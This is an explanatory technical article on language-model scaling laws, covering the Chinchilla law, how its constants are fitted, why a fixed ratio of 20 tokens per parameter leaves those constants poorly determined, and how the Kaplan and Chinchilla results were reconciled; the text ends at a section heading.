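# Compute-optimal allocation between model parameters and training tokens, and why a fixed ratio hides the scaling coefficients

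## What does a scaling law predict, and how is one fitted?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known scaling law for language models has two inputs, the number of parameters and the number of tokens of training text. Researchers fit it to the results of small training runs, then use it to forecast the error of a much larger run or to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and training on more tokens.

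The second use requires knowing how much of the error comes from limited model size and how much from limited data, and the two can be hard to separate. If every run in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters (20 is the figure most often quoted as best), tokens and parameters rise together. The formula may then match the results very closely even though its coefficients are almost undetermined.

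### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about 0.7 words. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training. N is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights in large matrices) that training sets.

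The error here is the cross-entropy loss. It is the average, over all positions in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Guessing uniformly at random among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the correct token. The loss depends on the list of possible tokens, so losses from models with different lists are not directly comparable.

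A scaling law predicts loss. A model's ability to do tasks such as arithmetic or writing a working program changes less regularly with scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of such tasks improve predictably. They also cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they are trained on the same data, which is why loss is still the quantity to forecast.

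### Where C ≈ 6ND comes from

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations used in training, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It can be derived from N and D.

When a token passes forward through the network, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training then runs a backward pass to work out how the loss would change with each weight, since this determines the direction in which to adjust it. The backward pass costs twice as much. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it, every matrix needs two calculations here, each as large as the forward one. The first gives the gradient for the weights themselves. The second gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the preceding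 layer needs for its own calculation. So the backward pass takes 4N operations per token, the two passes together take 6N, and over D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. By the same rule, training DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

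The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the others in its context, because its compute depends on context length as well as on N. The omission is small at ordinary context lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, counted the full compute for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found totals between 1% below and 10% above 6ND. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, attention dominates the compute only once the context exceeds eight times the width of the model, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. Some models now have much longer contexts, and Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, warn that the approximation may fail for them. Where it does hold, doubling the parameters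 at a fixed C halves the number of tokens.

### Power laws and the Chinchilla law

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another: y = a/x^p. Each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^−p, regardless of the size of x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − p log x, so plotting log y against log x gives a straight line with slope −p. The same line appears if x and y are plotted on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, and it can be extended with a ruler.

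Kaplan and colleagues found such lines for language models. When data were plentiful, the loss fell as N to the power −0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the result was influential because the lines stayed straight over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small models to predict the performance of one that is expensive to train.

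A pure power law does fall towards zero, though, and the loss on real text cannot, because text is never wholly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a sum of a constant and two power laws, now known as the Chinchilla law:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because the text itself is uncertain. The model term, A/N^α, is the penalty for finite size, the amount by which the loss of the best possible network with N parameters exceeds E. The data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for finite training, since a real network takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks as N or D grows, and the scale coefficients A and B set how large it is at a given N or D.

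A and B are hard to interpret. Taken literally, A is the size of the model term for a network with one parameter, about eight orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest models in the study. A coefficient can therefore be in the hundreds or thousands even though the term it produces is less than one. For the same reason, a small change in the exponent requires a large change in the coefficient to fit the same data.

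Because the law adds separate terms for model size and data, it also assumes that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount, given the same starting D. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Skaling* and propose a law in which size and data interact.

For a worked prediction, the constants can come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who refitted the law to data from the original study:

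L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For 1 billion parameters, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, and the model term is 482.01/1,350 = 0.357. For 20 billion tokens, D^0.3658 is about 5,863, and the data term is 2085.43/5,863 = 0.356. Adding the irreducible 1.817 gives a loss of 2.530. The table shows the effect of doubling either input or both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
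|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.281 | 0.356 | 2.454 |
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.276 | 2.450 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.281 | 0.276 | 2.374 |

Near this point, doubling the compute lowers the loss by almost the same amount whether it is done by doubling the parameters or the tokens. Increasing only one of them can lower the loss only so far. For example, a model of unlimited size trained on only 20 billion tokens would still have a loss of 2.173.

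Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give almost the same loss for the first run in the table, 2.531, even though their B is only about a fifth as large. In their fit, the data term is 0.48 and the irreducible loss is correspondingly lower. An accurate loss prediction is therefore weak evidence that the fitted constants are right.

### Fitting the constants

Theory gives only loose guidance on the five constants, so their values have to come from experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results for simplified settings that suggest exponents of one half, but their own fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. To fit a law, a research team trains models of various sizes for various lengths of time and records N, D and the final loss of each. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most studies are far smaller. Li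 and colleagues surveyed 51 papers. Most of those that gave the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

The basic fitting method is least squares. For any trial set of constants, the formula gives a predicted loss for every run. Least squares takes the difference between each predicted and measured loss, squares it, and chooses the constants that make the sum of these squares smallest. Squaring prevents misses in opposite directions from cancelling out. It also penalises large misses heavily, so one miss of 0.10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 0.01.

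A computer looks for the minimum by starting from a guess and adjusting the constants until the total error stops falling. This search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses. They also fitted the logarithm of the loss and replaced the squared error with a Huber function, which behaves like a square for small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. This reduces the effect of a few anomalous runs on the fitted curve.

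No fitting method can correct for badly trained models, because the formula has no term for a poor learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training). Any harm from one therefore looks like an effect of model size or data. Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each scale and kept the best, no scaling law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one only with 256.

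Once the constants are fitted, the formula gives a predicted loss for the N and D of a planned run. That prediction may be unreliable, so it is sensible to leave the largest pilot runs out of the fit and check whether the formula predicts their losses. Even if it does, the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with every further factor of ten in scale, as a simulation in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates.

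Laboratories accept this risk because they can typically train their largest models only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe. They usually know their budget in advance, as a number of chips for a number of weeks, and a mistake in the choice of N wastes the whole run. A successful forecast can save a lot of compute. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an open family of models, reports that the developers registered a prediction for their largest run before they knew its result. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and used about 10²³ operations. The prediction came within 0.2% of the final loss and was based on smaller runs that used 300 times less compute.

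Forecasters outside the laboratories can use the same arithmetic to estimate the loss a developer could reach from an estimate of how much compute it will have. Although each pilot run is cheap, Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, not the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a model.

### Two causes that move together

Least squares always returns an answer, but other answers may fit the data equally well. Suppose an office manager buys coffees and croissants every morning, always two coffees for each croissant, and the receipts show only the total price. Two coffees and one croissant cost £9, four and two cost £18, and six and three cost £27. A regression of the total on the two quantities could return £3 for a coffee and £3 for a croissant, or £4 and £1, or £2 and £5. Each pair of prices fits every receipt exactly. The receipts determine the combined price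 of two coffees and a croissant but not the price of each item, and another year of orders in the same ratio would not change that.

This is harmless while the manager's orders keep their usual proportions, since all the pairs then give the right total. When the proportions change, the pairs give different totals. For one coffee and five croissants, the three pairs predict £18, £9 and £27.

One unusual morning would be enough, in principle, to determine the prices. If the manager buys four coffees and three croissants, the amount above £18 is the price of a croissant. But if the total also includes a tip that varies by about a pound, the estimated price of a croissant can be off by that full pound, and the estimated price of a coffee by half as much in the opposite direction. The data now give a single best estimate of each price, but the estimates are so imprecise that they are nearly useless.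 Statisticians call this collinearity.

With the exponents held fixed, the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is linear in E, A and B. A fit can separate A from B only if 1/N^α and 1/D^β don't stay proportional across the training runs. When every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, both are powers of N, and they are exactly proportional only if α and β are equal. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a single ratio, only the gap between α and β distinguishes the two terms. That gap is 0.018 in the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

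## How does a scaling law divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens?

The gap between α and β also determines whether one ratio of tokens to parameters can be best at every budget. When training compute is fixed, C ≈ 6ND means that a larger model gets fewer tokens, so the model term A/N^α falls as N grows while the data term B/D^β rises. Loss is high for a very large model trained on very few tokens and for a tiny model trained on a vast number. It is lowest at a size in between, which can be found exactly using calculus.

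### Minimising the loss at a fixed budget

The budget fixes the number of tokens at D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the Chinchilla law leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Plotted against the logarithm of N, this is a falling exponential plus a rising one, so it has exactly one minimum. The slope there is zero:

dL/dN = −αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N, and writing 1/D for 6N/C, gives the balance condition:

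αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side, times 0.01, is roughly how much the loss falls if the model grows by 1%. The right side, times 0.01, is roughly how much it falls with 1% more tokens. At a fixed budget, 1% more of one means about 1% less of the other. If the two gains differ, a developer can lower the loss by moving compute to whichever gives the larger gain. Videau and colleagues derive the same rule for any smooth loss surface, and their own law, in which size and data interact, leads to the same formula for the optimum.

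Under the balance condition, the ratio of the model term to the data term is β/α, so the two terms are equal only if the exponents are equal.

Substituting for D once more gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)(C/6)^β, and therefore

N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = G^(−1)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and the asterisks mark the compute-optimal values. Hoffmann and colleagues published these formulas with the law. It may look odd that the data exponent β governs the growth of the model. The reason is that if the data term shrinks quickly, a modest increase in tokens keeps it in balance, and more of the new compute can go into parameters. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times more compute calls for 3.26 times more parameters and 3.07 times more tokens.

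Dividing D* by N* gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters:

D*/N* = G^(−2)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

### When the best ratio stays constant

If α = β, the exponent on C is zero, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. This ratio is very sensitive to the scale coefficients. With both exponents at 0.35, doubling B with A fixed multiplies it by about seven.

If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes with compute. With the refitted constants, the power of C is −0.025, so the ratio falls by about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute, and halving it would take twelve such increases. In the original constants, α is larger than β and the power is +0.087, which raises the ratio by 22% per tenfold increase. This adds up over a wide range of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections from their fitted surface rise from 23 tokens per parameter for a model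 with 400 million parameters to 143 for one with 10 trillion.

Takano (2023) used this drift to criticise Cerebras-GPT, a family of models whose developers gave every size 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants implied a ratio that rises with compute, and Takano took this to explain why the models looked undertrained beside others. The refit weakens the argument because its ratio falls slightly, though the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the ratio rises or falls. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponent of C in the formula for N* at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. A constant ratio corresponds to 0.5, which is less than one standard error away.

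Whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute may also differ from one set of training runs to another. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly from Farseer, an existing collection of 404 runs, and looked for the points where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens had the same effect on loss. The best ratio fell by nearly 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Chinchilla law, fitted to the same runs, predicted a slight rise. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, far beyond any of the runs, the fitted law gave about 380 tokens per parameter, and extending the trend in the measured slopes gave between 20 and 40. On a second set of runs, which the team trained itself, the fitted exponents implied a rising ratio.

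The formulas also require any drift to follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their results, with the best model size growing more slowly at high compute, but they left it out of the law.

### Two answers for the Chinchilla budget

DeepMind spent 5.76 × 10²³ operations on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and then set out to spend the same amount better on Chinchilla. For this budget C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The original constants, in the more precise form that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files, are

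L(N,D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The table works through the formulas with these constants and with the refit.

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| αA/βB | 1.178 | 0.220 |
| G | 1.300 | 0.120 |
| Power of C/6 in the ratio | +0.0870 | −0.0252 |
| Best number of parameters | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.38 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
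| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The first column reproduces the 40 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues projected from their fitted surface. Their other two methods projected a larger model, and they trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio was almost exactly right according to the refit. The original constants were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early.

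At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fits differ mainly in the estimated benefit of more data. An extra 1% of tokens lowers the loss by 0.00041 under the original constants, but by only 0.00028 under the refit. The estimated benefit of a larger model is nearly the same, since 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 0.00029 under the original constants and 0.00028 under the refit. A developer who trusted the original constants would therefore keep moving compute from parameters to tokens until the balance condition was met, at 59 tokens per parameter.

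Besiroglu and colleagues describe the two recommendations as about 70 and about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants give a ratio of 70, but at a budget about seven times larger.

Even rounding the constants affects the result. With the exponents printed in the paper, 0.34 and 0.28, Takano obtained 92 tokens per parameter. Changing them to 0.33 and 0.29, with A and B unchanged, lowers the ratio to about 21.

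The two sets of constants give similar ratios at the scale of the experiments, but the difference grows with distance from that scale. Both give a best ratio of about 24 tokens per parameter at roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, towards the lower end of the budgets in the original study. At 10²⁶ operations they give 93 and 16. For budgets of that size and above, Besiroglu and colleagues found that any ratio between 4 and 40 was consistent with their fit.

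### The cost of missing the best ratio

A factor of three in the ratio sounds serious. Its cost depends on how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum.

The case of equal exponents is the simplest. Suppose the ratio of tokens to parameters is r times too high at a fixed budget. The model is then too small by a factor of √r, and the number of tokens is too large by the same factor. At the optimum the two terms of the law were equal. Now the model term has grown by a factor of r^(α/2), and the data term has shrunk by that factor. The reducible loss, which is the part above E, therefore changes by the average of r^(α/2) and r^(−α/2). That average is a standard function, the hyperbolic cosine, and for α = β = 0.35

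reducible loss ÷ its minimum = cosh(0.175 ln r)

A ratio that is r times too low gives the same result.

Converting the penalty into compute requires knowing how fast the minimum loss falls as the budget grows. Substituting N* and D* into the law shows that the lowest reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.175) here. Canceling the penalty therefore takes cosh(0.175 ln r)^(1/0.175) times as much compute.

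| Ratio too high or too low by a factor of | Rise in reducible loss | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 57% |
| 100 | 34% | 439% (5.4 times as much in all) |

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, derived the penalty for exponents that need not be equal. They were predicting how often models solve mathematics problems, using the negative logarithm of the success rate in place of the loss, but their formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law. In the notation used here, the reducible part grows by the factor

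Φ = [β(N/N*)^(−α) + α(N/N*)^β]/(α+β)

They measure the error in allocation by N/N*, which is off by a factor of only √r when D/N is off by a factor of r. With equal exponents, their formula reduces to the hyperbolic cosine above. Unequal exponents make the penalty asymmetric, but only slightly for language models. Under the original Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss rises by 6.6% when D/N is ten times too high and by 6.3% when it is ten times too low.

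The formula shows how much the disagreement over Chinchilla matters for loss and compute. If the refitted constants are right, training at 59 tokens per parameter instead of 18 would have raised the loss by 0.003, and about 13% more compute would have offset the increase. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, barely one token per parameter, where the refit recommends 18. By the same calculation, its loss was about 0.02 higher than necessary, and a model trained at the recommended ratio could have matched it with half the compute.

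Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, call this waste "deadweight compute loss". They measure it as a share of the budget spent, so the 18% of extra compute in the table would be a 15% loss. Their main case is Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They read the results of Meta's pilot runs off a published chart and fitted them in two ways. The simpler method gave a token count about 60% higher than the fit of the whole surface. If the surface fit is right, using the higher count wastes 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The equal-exponent formula gives a similar loss of about 7%, since 60% too many tokens at a fixed budget puts the ratio off by a factor of 1.6², or 2.56.

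Keeping a fixed ratio when the best ratio changes with scale also wastes compute. At 10²⁶ operations, training with 20 tokens per parameter needs 0.4% more compute than the best split to reach the same loss under the refitted constants. Under the original constants it needs 20% more, and that extra compute is about 34 times Chinchilla's training budget. Schaeffer and colleagues show that with a fixed ratio the reducible loss eventually falls only as fast as the slower of its two terms, so the waste keeps growing with scale unless the exponents are equal.

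Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. A model trained at four times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs 18% more training compute to reach the same loss as the compute-optimal model, but has 54% as many parameters. It therefore uses less compute each time someone runs it, and if it has many users, the compute saved can soon exceed the extra training compute. According to Czech and colleagues, developers typically overtrain small and medium-sized production models in this way, while the largest models in a family are often close to compute-optimal.

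### A flat minimum is hard to locate

When N is close to the optimum N*, Schaeffer and colleagues' penalty is approximately 1 + (αβ/2)(ln(N/N*))². The excess loss is proportional to the square of ln(N/N*), so halving that logarithm cuts the excess loss by three quarters. This is why a rough rule can do well even where the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies a lot.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) contains a striking example. Between budgets of 3 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ operations, the best model size grew from about 2.5 million parameters to about 700 million. By C ≈ 6ND, the best ratio must have fallen from about 80 tokens per parameter to between 3 and 4. Yet training every model on 20 tokens per parameter gave a loss within 1% of the fitted optimum across the whole range. (That is 1% of the total loss, irreducible part included, so the percentage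 is smaller than it would be for the reducible loss alone.)

The same flatness makes the best ratio difficult to measure. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the refitted law gives a reducible loss of about 0.71. Doubling or halving the best ratio adds only 0.005 to that loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered their losses from the colours of points in a published figure, which limited their accuracy to about 0.01. With an error of that size, a comparison of two runs can fail to distinguish the best ratio from one 2.6 times higher or lower. If the true optimum were 20 tokens per parameter, any ratio from about 8 to 52 could look optimal. Using many runs averages out some of the error, and runs far from the minimum help because the loss changes faster there, but locating the minimum from those runs requires assuming the shape of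 the curve in between.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3 family, plots a loss curve for each of several compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. The curves become flatter around their minimum as the budget grows, so Meta concluded that small changes in the split between parameters and tokens would have relatively little effect on its flagship model's performance.

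The Chinchilla law predicts this flattening, because the penalty is a percentage of the reducible loss, which shrinks as the budget grows. With the refitted constants, the reducible loss falls to about a quarter over that range of budgets, and the rise in loss from a given misallocation falls with it. The share of compute wasted stays the same, however. With both exponents equal to 0.35, a ratio that is off by a factor of four requires 18% more compute to reach the same loss at every scale. For a budget the size of Llama 3's, that 18% is about twelve times the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, even though the same mistake would raise the loss more in a pilot run.

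## Where does the figure of 20 tokens per parameter come from, and how general is it?

The figure of 20 comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which overturned earlier advice from OpenAI. The two can be compared by the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, where N* is the best model size for compute C. Because C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters as C^(1−2a). This ratio stays constant if a is 0.5 and falls with compute if a is larger. Even when the ratio is constant, its value depends on the coefficient in front of the power law, and could be 5, 20 or 60.

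### OpenAI's case for very large models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the optimal parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.73. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." With that exponent, a model trained with ten times more compute should have 5.4 times more parameters but only 1.9 times more tokens, which cuts the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by almost two thirds.

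This advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Most of the large models that followed were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, even as parameter counts grew. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

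Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two of their scaling laws contradicted each other at large compute budgets. Under their best allocation, the predicted loss fell as C^−0.050. But they had also measured how low the loss could go with a limited amount of data, and because their allocation increased tokens so slowly, that limit fell only as about C^−0.03. With enough compute, the predicted loss would drop below the limit, which is impossible. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance there. Gopher's compute budget was two thirds of that. With hindsight, a simpler explanation is that the number of tokens should have been growing faster.

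### Three estimates of the best ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways. One of them, the envelope method, uses the full loss curve of each training run. They took models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, over lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. In every run the learning rate decayed tenfold over the planned length. They then plotted all the curves as loss against compute and traced the lower envelope, which is the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of compute. At 1,500 compute values along this envelope, they recorded which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had been trained on by that point. They fitted straight lines to these points on logarithmic axes and found that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as compute to the power of 0.50.

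The points with the lowest loss for their compute all lay in the last 15% of a run. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the model has a higher loss than one of the same size that has seen the same number of tokens but is about to finish a shorter run. The method therefore needed several runs for each size, even though the loss at every smaller number of tokens can be read from a single run.

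The parabola method, which finds the best model size separately at each of nine budgets, gave an exponent of 0.49. The surface fit, which estimates all five constants of the Chinchilla law at once, gave 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues gauged the uncertainty by repeating each analysis on 100 random subsets of the data. The middle 80% of the estimates ran from 0.488 to 0.502 for the envelope, from 0.462 to 0.534 for the parabolas and from 0.454 to 0.455 for the surface, all far below 0.73. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because the surface fit reused the runs from the other two methods.

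They also projected how many tokens a compute-optimal model of a given size would need. Dividing by the number of parameters gives these ratios:

| Parameters | Envelope | Parabolas | Surface fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The rule of 20 therefore summarizes the envelope method well at every size and the parabola method well at small sizes, but it does not describe the published surface fit. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that this surface did not fit the data well, and their refit gave results close to those of the other two methods.

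### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end for Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as many tokens.

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Expert forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks. Chinchilla also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave that result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on much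 more text, so it was more likely to have seen the test passages. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

The two models differed in more than their ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of training text. In smaller trials the optimiser alone improved the loss, so it probably accounts for part of the gain.

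A smaller experiment offers a cleaner comparison. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and proportions for both. The smaller model, trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, finished with a lower loss than the larger one, trained on about 7.

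Both comparisons show that the earlier models were too large for their compute budgets, but they don't establish 20 as the best ratio. Under the refitted constants, a model with 59 tokens per parameter would have had almost the same loss as one with 20, and would also have beaten Gopher.

### Why the two exponents disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall in runs that were stopped early. The loss in those runs was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to the length of the run, which made training on few tokens look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best allocation.

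Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the older result and then correcting one feature at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent after each step, and the corrections are cumulative. The last column gives the range of best ratios across the budgets they tested on RefinedWeb, the larger collection.

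| Step | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

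The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts of parameters and compute. In the reproduction, the omission understated the size of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%.

The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan and colleagues set it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For a small model on a small budget, that is as long as the whole run should be. Such models had to train for longer than would otherwise be best to get past the warm-up, which inflated the measured optimal number of tokens at small budgets and made its growth at larger budgets look slow. Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up to one token per parameter.

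Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, but this lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by tuning the optimiser for each model size. The original batch of 524,288 tokens was so large that a small compute-optimal model trained for only a few hundred steps, and smaller batches needed different optimiser settings. The tuned runs kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so decay cannot be essential to Chinchilla's result. Porian and colleagues tuned these settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could make the result circular, but the choice of ratio made little difference in a further check.

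Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more of the blame on the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers for the network to work on. The size of this table is proportional to the network's width. If depth grows in step with width, the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width, and so the table grows as the cube root of the rest. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated

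total parameters = N + 47,491 N^(1/3)

where N here excludes the embeddings. They make up about 5% of a model with N = 1 billion, half of one with N = 10 million and over 80% of one with N = 1 million.

Pearce and Song then rewrote the Chinchilla law with N as the parameter count without embeddings. In a very small model nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of N, and the model term falls as N^(−α/3). The exponent therefore changes from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it rises from 0.51 to 0.76, and it is higher still over a short range of intermediate sizes. Pearce and Song simulated training curves over Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes and fitted a single power law to them. They obtained 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published.

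They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap, but they give the parameter count different weight. Porian and colleagues needed three corrections to reach 0.5, while Pearce and Song came close with one, partly because they started from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit gave an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 with a formula that adjusted for their oversized batches. Porian and colleagues reproduced the raw fit, whereas Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted one. Pearce and Song's simulation also applies the Chinchilla law to models with as few as 790 parameters, over 50,000 times smaller than any in the Chinchilla study. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step training runs are better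 evidence of how much each cause contributed.

Compute-optimal models are never trained to convergence, and Porian and colleagues recovered Chinchilla's exponent without training to convergence. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the discrepancy to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged.

### How far errors in the parameter count move the ratio

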